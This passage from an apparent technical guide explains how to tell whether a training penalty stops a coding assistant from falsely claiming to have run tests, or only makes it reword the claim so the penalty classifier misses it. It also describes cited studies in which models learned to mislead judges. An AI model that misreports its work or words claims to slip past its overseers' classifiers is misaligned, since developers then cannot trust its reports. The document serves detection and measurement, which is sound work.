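Deng and colleagues tested the on-policy case with single GRPO updates on maths problems, and some correct answers became less likely. This is a form of likelihood displacement, in which responses that training was meant to favour become less likely. Likelihood displacement also occurs in refusal training. In the maths experiments, they traced the effect to wrong answers that closely resembled correct ones. The correct answers whose probability rose least were typically competing with wrong answers that were nearly correct or had the right result in the wrong format. A penalty on a whole response pushes down the probability of every token in it, including tokens in the reasoning steps it shares with correct responses.

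False and honest test reports also share much of their text, since both describe the same edit to the same function, so the penalty could make honest reports from the starting model less likely too. Dropping the penalties would not clearly solve this. In the maths experiments, an update without them raised the probability of many correct answers several times as much as the update with them did. But when Deng and colleagues fully trained a model that way, its average performance was 1.3% lower than with standard GRPO.

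A follow-up by an overlapping team, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, examined longer training runs in which models learned to answer questions with a search engine. At first the reward rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed about level. Between roughly steps 60 and 120, the reward kept rising but that likelihood steadily declined, so the models were answering correctly more often even as individual correct responses became less probable. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, and the run eventually collapsed. When the team applied single updates to separate questions during steps 120 to 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions.

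Part of the cause was again text shared by correct and incorrect responses. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so penalising them also penalised a good first step. The model's next-token predictions also became more spread out during training, whereas Ren and Sutherland saw them become more concentrated. A fixed text can therefore score low after either change.

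*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* used a method called endpoint probing, which compares the direction of the update at each earlier checkpoint with the direction that would make the final model's responses more likely. This separates the effect of rewarding some responses from the effect of penalising others, which a plain log-probability score cannot do. The method's estimates agreed almost perfectly with the measured effect of single updates.

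When training consisted only of penalties, the penalties consistently moved the model towards its final responses, as the squeezing account would suggest. In on-policy reinforcement learning, including GRPO, rewarded responses moved the model towards its final responses and penalties moved it away. This weakens the case that squeezing explains every new wording that appears after reinforcement learning. The paper's experiments covered general helpfulness and tool use. If the same method were applied to the false claims that survive the penalty, it might show that updates from rewarded responses had made those claims more likely. In that case, the reward function was probably failing to detect that wording.

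The final responses resemble the new exemplars of the mirror formula, except that in most of these experiments the final model always chose its most likely next token instead of sampling at random. This kind of endpoint probing shows the direction of training, but its scores don't give an upper bound on the change in the behaviour rate.

### Control strings

Scoring other fixed texts alongside the exemplars helps to separate a targeted effect from general drift. The most useful controls are acceptable responses to the same prompts, here honest reports, which the developer can take from the same batch of starting rollouts. If C is the set of all responses without the behaviour, the identity applies to C as well, and subtracting one average from the other gives

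mean Δ_k(false) − mean Δ_k(honest) = change in log-odds of B − [KL_B − KL_C]

The log-odds of B are log [P(B) / (1 − P(B))], and the two KL terms measure how far the wording of each kind of report has moved since the start of training. If the wording of false and honest reports has drifted equally, the KL terms cancel and the difference gives the true change in log-odds.

False and honest reports rarely drift equally, because the penalty acts directly on the false ones. In the two-wording example, KL_B is 1.66. If KL_C were 1.20, the honest reports would average −1.19 and the difference would be −0.52. That is much closer to the true change of −0.06 than the raw −1.71 is, but it still overstates how much of the behaviour was removed. If honest reports fall as far as false ones, the exemplar scores show no sign of a targeted effect. A larger fall in the false reports means that training has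 affected them in particular, though it may only have changed their wording.

A baseline of this kind can reveal an effect that isn't visible in raw scores. Ren and Sutherland used the starting model's own answers to measure general drift during ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses. Rephrasings of both preferred and rejected responses eventually became less likely, but those of preferred responses fell more slowly than the baseline, while those of rejected responses fell at about the baseline rate. Training on the rejected responses instead reversed the pattern.

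Scoring rephrasings of the exemplars shows how far the effect extends beyond the penalised words. If the log-probability of "I ran the test suite" falls by five nats while its rephrasings fall only as much as honest reports do, the effect is probably confined to that wording. If the rephrasings also fall further than the honest reports, the penalty has affected other wordings of the claim too. Even then, some phrasing outside the set may have gained probability, so rephrasings can't establish that the behaviour rate has fallen.

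It also matters who writes the rephrasings. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT response affected the scores of other ChatGPT responses regardless of their meaning, apparently because the responses share a style. To reduce this problem, the developer could have the starting model rephrase its own reports.

As a related control, the developer scores the same report, "I ran the test suite and all 14 tests pass", after a command log in which the assistant did run the tests and all 14 passed. If training makes the report much less likely after both this log and the one without a test run, the assistant has learned to avoid the phrase even when it is accurate. If the report becomes less likely only after the log without a test run, the assistant has learned to make the claim depend on the evidence, at least in this wording.

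The log-probability of unrelated text, such as an answer to a different request or a random English sentence, shows only broad changes in the model. A large fall suggests that training has disturbed much more than test reports. A steady value is less informative, since the wording of test reports could change a great deal without affecting unrelated text. Shuffled words are an even weaker control. In Ren and Sutherland's fine-tuning runs, they became steadily less likely because other text was becoming more likely.

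### When to redraw the exemplars

The gap between the old-exemplar and new-exemplar averages equals the sum of the two KL divergences, so it measures how much the wording has changed. In the two-wording example it is 2.78 nats. A reasonable rule is to redraw the exemplars once the gap is larger than the change the developer needs to detect. With a bracket 2.78 nats wide, the developer usually can't confirm a halving of the behaviour rate, which is a change of only 0.7 nats.

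Redrawing exemplars at intermediate checkpoints narrows the bracket. Suppose the developer had also drawn exemplars halfway through training, when the two wordings had probabilities of 0.08 and 0.115. Scoring old and new exemplars over each half separately, then adding the results, gives a bracket of −0.85 to +0.55 instead of −1.71 to +1.07. The bracket narrows because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two half-sized changes together produce about half the error of one large change.

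The developer should keep scoring the original set after drawing a new one, because a rise in the original set's average is still good evidence that the behaviour is returning. Each set needs its own starting scores, or the redraw will show up as a jump in the average.

If the later checkpoint makes very few false claims, the developer may not find enough to form a new set. Finding them also requires sampling and classifying fresh rollouts, which already gives a direct estimate of the behaviour rate.

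## Sampling fresh responses and classifying them

Each sampled response that makes the false claim counts once, however it phrases the claim. A change in wording alone, such as from "I ran the test suite" to "Confirmed against the test suite", therefore leaves the expected count unchanged, provided the classifier recognises both wordings. Most of the care in this method goes into the classifier for that reason.

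### From prompts to a rate

The developer works through six steps.

1. Fix the prompts, the tools and the sampling settings, and use the same ones at every checkpoint.
2. Draw several rollouts per prompt at each checkpoint.
3. Pool the rollouts from all checkpoints, shuffle them and hide the checkpoint labels. A person who knows that a report comes from the end of training may expect it to be honest.
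4. Classify the whole pool with one frozen classifier, keeping the same model version, instructions and score threshold throughout.
5. Check a random sample from each checkpoint by hand, including responses that the classifier marked clean.
6. Report each checkpoint's rate with a confidence interval, whose width depends on the number of prompts as well as the number of rollouts.

The developer also needs a rule for unfinished rollouts. An assistant that times out before writing its closing report can't make a false claim in it, so a checkpoint that times out more often would look more honest. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken software systems, reruns only the attempts that failed because of the testing infrastructure and counts agent timeouts as results. The developer could do the same and report the share of unfinished rollouts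 next to the behaviour rate.

### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

The developer should sample with the deployed product's temperature and truncation to predict what users will see. Temperature 1 without truncation is better for comparing the counts with exemplar scores, as it is for drawing exemplars. Xun and colleagues used those settings to draw 50 million responses for each prompt in their benchmark.

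Truncation can distort the measured change in a behaviour's rate between checkpoints, as well as the rate itself. Suppose one token makes the report's claim false and the only alternative makes it honest, and the false token's probability is 4% at one checkpoint and 6% at the next. Top-p truncation at 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%. At the first checkpoint, the honest token has a probability of 96%, so the false token is dropped and the measured rate is zero. At the second, the honest token has a probability of 94%, so both tokens are kept and the measured rate rises to 6%.

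Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, is the extreme case. It gives the same response every time the developer repeats a prompt. In the same set-up, the developer would not see a fall in the probability of the false claim from 40% to 1%, because the greedy response is honest at both checkpoints. But a rise from 49% to 51% would change the response from honest to false.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour greedy decoding misses. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, without trying to trick the models into answering. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1. The corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.0% and 27.1% for Phi-4.

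The 74% is not a behaviour rate. A request counts once whether it produced one harmful answer or 5,000, and a request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting. The same arithmetic applies to classifier errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would count even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that greedy decoding misses behaviour that sampling finds, and weaker evidence about how many requests have a real risk. The average share of flagged rollouts is much less sensitive to rare errors of this kind, and it is the figure the developer needs. (Angell and colleagues also estimated low rates from far fewer samples, by drawing from a deliberately altered model and reweighting the results.)

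### What each kind of classifier can recognise

| Classifier | How it would look for false test claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | Searches the report for set phrases | Misses other wordings |
| Program check | Searches the command log for a test run | Can't interpret the report |
| Language-model judge | Reads the report and the log | Error rates vary with style |
| Person | Reads the report and the log | Slow and expensive |

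A pattern match also depends on exact wording. It adds up the probability of every response that contains the phrase, so it covers far more text than one exemplar, but a penalty on the phrase affects both in the same way. In the earlier example with two wordings, a search for "ran the test suite" would show a fall from 15% to 1%, while the behaviour rate fell only from 20% to 19%. A search for "test suite" would catch both wordings, but also honest reports such as "I have not run the test suite". Xun and colleagues avoided the problem by defining each behaviour as a pattern, such as the presence of a Chinese character, but a false claim can't be defined that way.

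A program can check what the assistant did, regardless of what its report claims. Fu and colleagues used programs to test each repaired system under continued traffic and again after a restart or a repeat of the fault. These checks rejected reports of repairs that had never happened. They stopped grading whether agents had named the right fault, partly because pattern-based checks proved brittle. They also required every check to pass a known correct repair and fail a run that did nothing. The developer should test a log check in a similar way, since it could miss tests run through a script or a command such as "make check".

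For the coding assistant, the two halves of the definition call for different classifiers. A program can exclude every rollout whose log contains a test run, and a language-model judge can then decide which of the remaining reports claim that tests were run. If claiming to have tested the new code after testing only the old code counts as a false claim, the program must also check the order of commands.

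Judges are flexible, but their error rates depend on how a response is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles without changing their meaning. New human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly. But when the responses were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for one judge and from 2% to 12% for another. A list format slightly improved every judge's accuracy. These judges were classifying harmful content, not false claims, but a penalty that changes how an assistant writes its reports could similarly change a judge's error rate.

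Training can also cause false alarms. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tracked misbehaviour across checkpoints of open models. Their initial judges had worked well for Claude but flagged gibberish, confusion and deflection from these models as misaligned. One judge read strategic intent into garbled reasoning, which reinforcement learning sometimes produces. Golechha and colleagues replaced these judges with a single, stricter one.

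### Correcting the rate for classifier errors

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of false claims that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of all other responses that it leaves unflagged. The share of responses it flags is therefore

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

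Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges and found that it reduced the error in estimated win rates for all six chatbots they examined.

Suppose the assistant makes false claims in 2% of rollouts. That is a realistic order of magnitude, since *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of a set of real coding sessions. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the classifier flags 1.8% of rollouts correctly and 0.98% by mistake, so the measured rate is 2.78%. If training halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate becomes 0.9% + 0.99% = 1.89%. This is a fall of only 32%, because the false alarms barely change. The correction recovers the true rates of 2% and 1%.

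A program check reduces the false alarms. If only 10% of rollouts have no test run in the log, and the judge reads only those, a true rate of 2% gives a measured rate of 1.88%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures how often agents overstep the limits of a task, instead counts violations confirmed by a program and adds an estimate from a judge that flags too much. Its main results use the judge's uncorrected rate, and it reports the corrected figure as a sensitivity analysis.

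That caution is reasonable, because the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled responses. At low rates, specificity matters most. A specificity estimate of 99% from 200 honest reports adds about 1.5 percentage points of uncertainty either way to the corrected rate, which is nearly as large as the rate itself. Lee and colleagues' interval includes this source of error. Under their rule for dividing a labelling budget, the developer would label about eleven honest reports for every false one here.

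Comparing two checkpoints is easier if the classifier's error rates are the same at both. The difference between the corrected rates is then the difference between the uncorrected rates divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), and most of the uncertainty about specificity cancels. In this example, the difference is 0.89 percentage points / 0.89 = 1 percentage point. Lee and colleagues show that the correction also works when the share of positive cases differs between the hand-labelled set and the responses under test. The classifier must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

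A penalty can break that condition. Suppose the true rate stays at 2%, but the assistant rewords its false claims and the classifier catches only 50% of the new wordings. The reading drops to 1% + 0.98% = 1.98%, close to the 1.89% that a real halving would produce. Correcting it with the old sensitivity gives 1.10%, which increases the apparent fall from 29% to 45%. With the sensitivity re-estimated on the new reports, the formula gives 2% again.

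A drop in the classifier's specificity can hide real progress. If garbled or unfamiliar reports raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% while the true rate of the behaviour halves, the measured rate rises slightly, from 2.78% to 2.88%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with real data that applying the same correction to two models can make the comparison between them worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A different method, which used labelled answers from each model separately, correctly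 put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap.

Two checkpoints from one training run usually resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, and a false-claim classifier should be far more accurate than that biology judge. The developer should still estimate and report the classifier's error rates separately for each checkpoint, as Fiedler advises doing for each model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also supports this, because it found that safety judges validated on one model's responses became less reliable on other models' responses.

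### Why the penalty classifier should not judge success

The classifier that assigns the penalty is the one most likely to lose sensitivity, because training favours the wordings it misses. Suppose it catches the false claim "I ran the test suite" but misses "Verified against the existing suite", which is equally false. In a group of rollouts that contains both, the second scores above average, so the update makes it more likely. At later checkpoints, the classifier measures how often the model still incurs the penalty, and that rate can fall to zero while the model continues to make false claims.

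Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on the scores of small judges and evaluated the checkpoints with a separate, larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the training judges gave scores without reasoning first, most models reached the top score from the judge they were trained on, while the separate judge's scores eventually fell.

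A separate judge is not always enough. When Liu and colleagues used training judges that reasoned and had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, the separate judge's scores rose too. They had to read the responses to discover that the models had learned to mislead it. One of these models also scored highly on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

A classifier's errors affect new prompts mainly when they follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it had known them before training. Neither overall accuracy nor the abstention rate revealed the loss. Errors without a pattern hardly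 spread. When a grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers, after training it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, which is what chance would give.

The model stopped naming those capitals because the judge had wrongly rejected correct answers. The coding assistant's developer is mainly worried about the opposite error, where a classifier wrongly accepts false claims. But if the penalty classifier consistently misses one type of false claim, the assistant could learn by the same mechanism to make that type of claim on requests it has never seen, though occasional random misses are less of a danger.

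Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies as judges of paired responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two judges each missed 10% of false claims, both would miss 1% of them if their errors were independent, but about 6% if the correlation were 0.56.

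Pairs of a leading model and a smaller open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the smaller judges were right only about two thirds of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the strongest overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different type of automated judge may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another class of judging model.

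Papers differ in whether they evaluate with the same judge they used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained models with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and reserved the larger GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation. This is a good arrangement, though the two GPT-OSS models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the same judge for training and for validation on held-out examples. Its validation scores rose, which is evidence that the gains extended beyond the training prompts, but they could also have risen because the model learned to exploit the judge. The paper acknowledges that it did not check the results with humans or a second judge.

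The developer of the coding assistant can use a program to check the command log for whether the tests ran. This is better than using a second judge because the program is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes about wording. A different judge can then read the reports, and the developer can measure its errors against hand labels.

### Re-auditing late checkpoints

Hand labels from the start of training measure the classifier's errors on the old wordings, so the developer needs to hand-label new responses from the late checkpoint. These must include responses that the classifier marked clean. The table shows why, using the example in which the true rate stays at 2% and sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%.

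| Out of 10,000 rollouts | Starting checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 278 | 198 |
| False claims among those | 180 | 100 |
| Marked clean | 9,722 | 9,802 |
| False claims among those | 20 | 100 |

A developer who checked only the flagged responses would remove the false alarms and conclude that the rate had fallen from 1.8% to 1.0%. This check would miss the false claims in responses marked clean. A random sample of 1,000 of those responses would contain about two false claims at the start and about ten at the late checkpoint.

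The two samples together give a direct estimate of the behaviour rate:

rate = share flagged × share of those that are false claims + share marked clean × share of those that are false claims

At the late checkpoint this is 1.98% × 100/198 + 98.02% × 100/9,802, or 2%. The estimate requires only random samples from both groups and accurate hand labels, so it does not depend on how the classifier behaved at any other checkpoint.

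The program check can reduce the work of reading 1,000 unflagged responses to find ten false claims. If 1,000 of the 10,000 rollouts have no test run in the log, they contain all 200 false claims. With the same error rates, the judge leaves 892 of these rollouts unflagged, including 100 with false claims, so the developer would find about eleven by reading 100. Reading a few of the rollouts that the program excluded is still worthwhile, in case it counted some other command as a test run.

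When the audit finds a wording that the classifier misses, the developer can revise the classifier, but then has to rerun it on the stored rollouts from every checkpoint. The developer also needs new hand labels to measure the revised classifier's errors, because it will do unusually well on the examples that prompted the revision.

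## Telling removal from rewording

Sampling fresh responses detects rewording if the classifier judges what a report claims, not how it is worded. Exemplar scoring alone can't detect it, because old exemplars lose probability whether the assistant stops making false claims or rewords them. The developer learns most from using both measurements, because a steep fall in exemplar scores alongside a steady sampled rate is the usual sign of rewording.

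### Reading the two measures together

| Exemplar score | Sampled rate | Likely reading | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | False claims are rarer, or the classifier misses their new wording | Hand-label late rollouts, including those marked clean |
| Down | Flat | The wording has changed and the behaviour has not | Sort the late false claims by wording |
| Flat | Down | The assistant's actions have changed, or one measurement is faulty | Count test runs in the logs, then hand-label |
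| Flat | Flat | The penalty has had little effect so far | Count the training rollouts that received the penalty |

When only the exemplar score falls, the penalty may not be the cause, since wording drifts in any training run. If the false reports have lost much more probability than honest reports from the same starting rollouts, the penalty has probably made the assistant avoid particular phrases, and the developer should look for wordings that the penalty's classifier misses.

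The two measurements together also give a rough size for the change of wording. Rearranging the identity for randomly drawn old exemplars gives

KL divergence of the wording = change in log behaviour rate − average change in exemplar score

In the earlier example with two wordings, the result is −0.05 − (−1.71) = 1.66 nats. If neither measurement changes, the result is zero, and any substitution is within measurement error. For long reports, the result also includes changes unrelated to the claim, such as a new way of describing the edit. A large result is therefore a reason to read the reports, not proof of substitution.

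The exemplar score should rarely stay flat while the rate falls. If the rate drops from 20% to 5%, the average exemplar score should fall by at least 1.39 nats, because the KL term can only lower it further. If the average has not moved, one of the conditions for that formula does not hold. The exemplars may be hand-written, the developer may have averaged over tokens or weighted the prompts differently, or the classifier may have become less sensitive.

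The assistant may also have learned to run the tests, which may barely change the score of an old closing report that follows a log with no test run. This is real progress, but the exemplar score shows a remaining weakness, which is that the assistant may go back to claiming that the tests ran if the test command is unavailable.

### When both measures fall for the wrong reason

In the two-wording example, the true rate falls only from 20% to 19%, but both measurements can suggest a much larger drop. Suppose the classifier catches every "I ran the test suite and all 14 tests pass" but only a fifth of the reports with "Confirmed against the test suite". The share of responses it flags then falls from 16% to 4.6%, a drop of 71%. The old exemplars lose 1.71 nats, which looks like a drop of 82%, so the two measurements seem to confirm each other.

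The exemplar scores and the classifier agree because both depend on the old wording. The overlap is even greater if the developer used this classifier to pick the exemplars. About 94% of them would then have the "I ran" wording, and their average score would fall by 2.46 nats. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that training removed the behaviour. To get labels that don't depend on wording, the developer needs a person to read each report alongside its command log and decide whether a user would believe that the tests had run.

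### Sorting the false claims by wording

The developer mixes rollouts from the starting and late checkpoints, hides which checkpoint each came from, and labels them by meaning. The developer then sorts the false claims into groups by wording. The same sorting rule has to cover both checkpoints and include a group for claims that fit nowhere else. If that group grows from the starting checkpoint to the late one, it probably contains a new wording.

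An invented result for 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint looks like this:

| Wording of the false claim | Starting checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the test suite" | 140 | 10 |
| "Confirmed against the test suite" | 45 | 110 |
| A table of invented results | 15 | 20 |
| "All checks are green" | 0 | 50 |
| All false claims | 200 | 190 |

The total has changed by only ten, which is well within sampling noise. The "I ran" wording has dropped from 70% of the false claims to 5%, and two other wordings have replaced it, a case of paraphrase substitution.

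Shares can mislead without the totals. If the late counts had been 10, 45, 15 and 0, the penalty would have removed most of one wording and left the others unchanged, and the behaviour rate would have fallen from 20% to 7%. The "Confirmed" wording would still have risen from 22.5% of the false claims to 64%, without becoming any more common.

The counts also need weights if the developer labels flagged and unflagged rollouts at different rates. When a person reads one in ten of the unflagged rollouts, each false claim found there stands for ten. New wordings are most common among the unflagged rollouts, so unweighted counts would understate substitution.

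Software can suggest groups. *Antislop* (2025) finds the phrases that a model overuses by comparing its output with human writing. The developer could adapt this to list the phrases that are more common in late false claims than in early ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tracks the names that a model repeats across stories, and hypothesises, without testing this, that the same method would work for opening lines and stock phrases. It also counts the first four words of sentences, and finds that the most common story opening accounts for 2.7–4.4% of openings in the median model and 22% in the most repetitive one. A similar count over closing reports could reveal a new stock phrase with little effort.

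A person still has to decide which phrases are forms of the same habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on one overused rhetorical figure, lists "Not only X, but Y" and "It is not X, it is Y" among the figure's forms, and a search for either would miss the other. Broader searches also match text that doesn't show the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes tracing a verbal habit through a family of creature words, and some of the uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

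Finally, the developer adds reports with the new wordings to the exemplar set and scores them at every saved checkpoint, including the starting one. The scores can show when each wording started becoming more likely, but not how much the behaviour rate rose, since the developer chose these wordings because they had become more common. The additions are most useful from then on, because the scores will now reflect any later change that suppresses "All checks are green".

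### Scoring a bank of paraphrases

A halfway remedy is to write many versions of the false claim in advance and score them all. This keeps the low cost of exemplar scoring and covers more than one wording. Let S be the set of responses in the bank and P(S) their total probability. The bank's *coverage* is P(S)/P(B), the share of the behaviour that it includes, so

log P(S) = log P(B) + log coverage

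This has the same form as the formula for a single exemplar. A better bank brings the last term closer to zero, but you can't tell from the bank alone how close it is.

In the two-wording example, a bank that contains both wordings correctly gives a total of 0.20 at the start and 0.19 later. If the bank contains only "I ran the test suite and all 14 tests pass", the total falls from 0.15 to 0.01, an apparent drop of 93%. The developer cannot tell from the scores whether the bank is missing a wording.

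Even with the complete bank, the developer will get a wrong answer by averaging log-probabilities. The log-probabilities of the two wordings change by −2.71 and +1.28 nats, so their average falls by 0.71 nats, which looks as if the behaviour has become half as likely. The developer has to add the probabilities first and then take the logarithm. Each entry must also be a complete response, because if one entry is the beginning of another, the sum counts some responses twice.

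Real reports are much harder to cover than this example. A thousand hand-written reports of 40 tokens, each with a log-probability of −60, would have a total probability of about 9 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with a behaviour rate of 0.2. Scoring only the sentence that makes the claim helps, but the developer then has to supply the text before it, so the result no longer measures how often the assistant reaches that point.

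Sampling can estimate coverage, the share of freshly sampled false claims that match a bank entry, but the same sample already gives the behaviour rate. Coverage measured at the start may also shrink during training. If one person wrote both the penalty's classifier and the bank, both are likely to miss the same phrases, and training favours those phrases. Penalising some text also makes similar text less likely, as Ren and Sutherland found with ChatGPT rephrasings, so a bank's score can drop because its entries resemble the penalised reports.

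A bank gives a valid lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If its entries have a total probability of 0.10 at the late checkpoint, the assistant makes the false claim at least 10% of the time on that prompt. A low total shows only that these particular texts are rare.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied likelihood displacement using single-token answers. They asked small models whether they would make a given statement. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they applied DPO to one prompt for 100 steps, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

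Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, averaging the largest fall within each run. By step 100, the probability of "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a leading space and by 0.26 without one, and that of "Yes" with a leading space had risen by 0.02. The model therefore still agreed almost every time, but a developer tracking only the exact token "Yes" would have seen its log-probability fall by 3.5 nats.

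Training can also move probability to a completion with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell, at its steepest, from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, "Yes" had gained an average of 0.40. By step 100, the largest gains were for "No" and "no" with leading spaces, at 0.44 and 0.40. A check at step 100 alone would have shown a rewording and missed the earlier shift to the opposite meaning, so one late checkpoint isn't enough to describe a whole run.

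Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a model uses to turn its internal state into token scores. If W₊, W₋ and W_z are the vectors for the preferred token, the rejected token and any other token z, then training on one such pair changes the log-probability of z by an amount proportional to the inner product ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩, plus a term that is the same for every token. When the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning, and the vectors of tokens with an opposite meaning can point in a similar direction.

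For longer responses, the size of the fall also depends on the model's internal states. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of those states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response. To test this, they trained three models on groups of 512 preference pairs chosen by CHES score. In every model, the groups with higher scores lost more probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the losses. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on shared words to guess how strongly training on one report will affect another.

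In a second experiment, with realistic responses, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of several hundred unsafe requests and trained models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. Training lowered both the probability of the preferred refusals and the overall refusal rate. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out requests. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, as did pairing human-labelled refusals with clearly harmful answers.

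In both experiments the preferred text lost probability. In the "Yes" experiment the behaviour continued in other spellings, but in the refusal experiment refusals became much rarer. Telling these outcomes apart required measuring meaning, by adding up the probabilities of the variants of "Yes" in the first experiment and by sampling and labelling answers in the second.

These results concern responses that training was meant to favour. When training penalises a behaviour, the developer wants the exemplars to become less likely, but the danger is that the probability moves to text with the same meaning. The experiments show that almost all of it can move this way, and that one string's log-probability doesn't reveal whether it has. They don't show how often a reinforcement learning penalty causes this. The CHES analysis explains why a favoured response becomes less likely when it resembles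 a rejected one, but it doesn't predict which new wording will replace a penalised claim. Razin and colleagues also leave open where the probability goes in general.

### Suppressed text that came back reworded

Research on copying gives more direct examples of rewording. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that models blocked from reproducing training text word for word produced close variants instead. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that this may be because a model rebuilds a memorised passage from general features of language, which would mean there is no single stored string to remove.

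*CopyBench* (2024) measured copying of literal text and copying of events and characters. A decoding filter cut literal copying to zero in every model tested with it, but copying of events and characters from the same books changed little. Without the filter, the rates for Llama2-13B were 0.1% for literal text, 0.3% for events and 2.0% for characters, so counting only literal copies would have missed most of the copying.

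In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), an intervention on Pythia-2.8B's internal activations reduced exact reproduction, while the share of outputs that were very similar but not identical to the original rose from 0.307 to 0.356. Some of that rise may be simple rewording, where outputs that used to match exactly now differ by a few words.

These methods act during generation and don't train the model. A filter doesn't change the probabilities the model has learned, so the model unsurprisingly produces the nearest permitted wording. A training penalty can change those probabilities, and its effect may spread to other wordings. The copying studies are therefore strong evidence that exact-match measures overstate removal, but weaker evidence about how much rewording a penalty would cause.

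There is less evidence on overused phrases. *Antislop* reports that its sampler and training method suppressed listed phrases more strongly than DPO or banning individual tokens did. Either removal or rewording could explain high suppression, and telling them apart would require examining what the model now writes in place of those phrases.

### A direct comparison: misgendering

In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared probability-based and generation-based measurements of whether a model uses the wrong pronoun for a person. They converted three existing datasets so that each could be used with both methods, and evaluated six models with the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

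The probability method takes a sentence with a blank, fills in each pronoun in turn and picks the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. The generation method lets the model continue the text for 50 tokens and checks the first pronoun. The two methods gave different results in 20.2% of cases overall and 24.2% of those with "xe".

Some disagreement follows from the design, because the probability method always picks the likeliest sentence while a sampler sometimes picks a less likely word. Suppose the next token is a pronoun of the right grammatical case, and let p* be the pronoun that the probability method selects. The chance that the sampler produces a different one is

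δ = 1 − Pr(p* | text before the blank) / Σ Pr(p | text before the blank)

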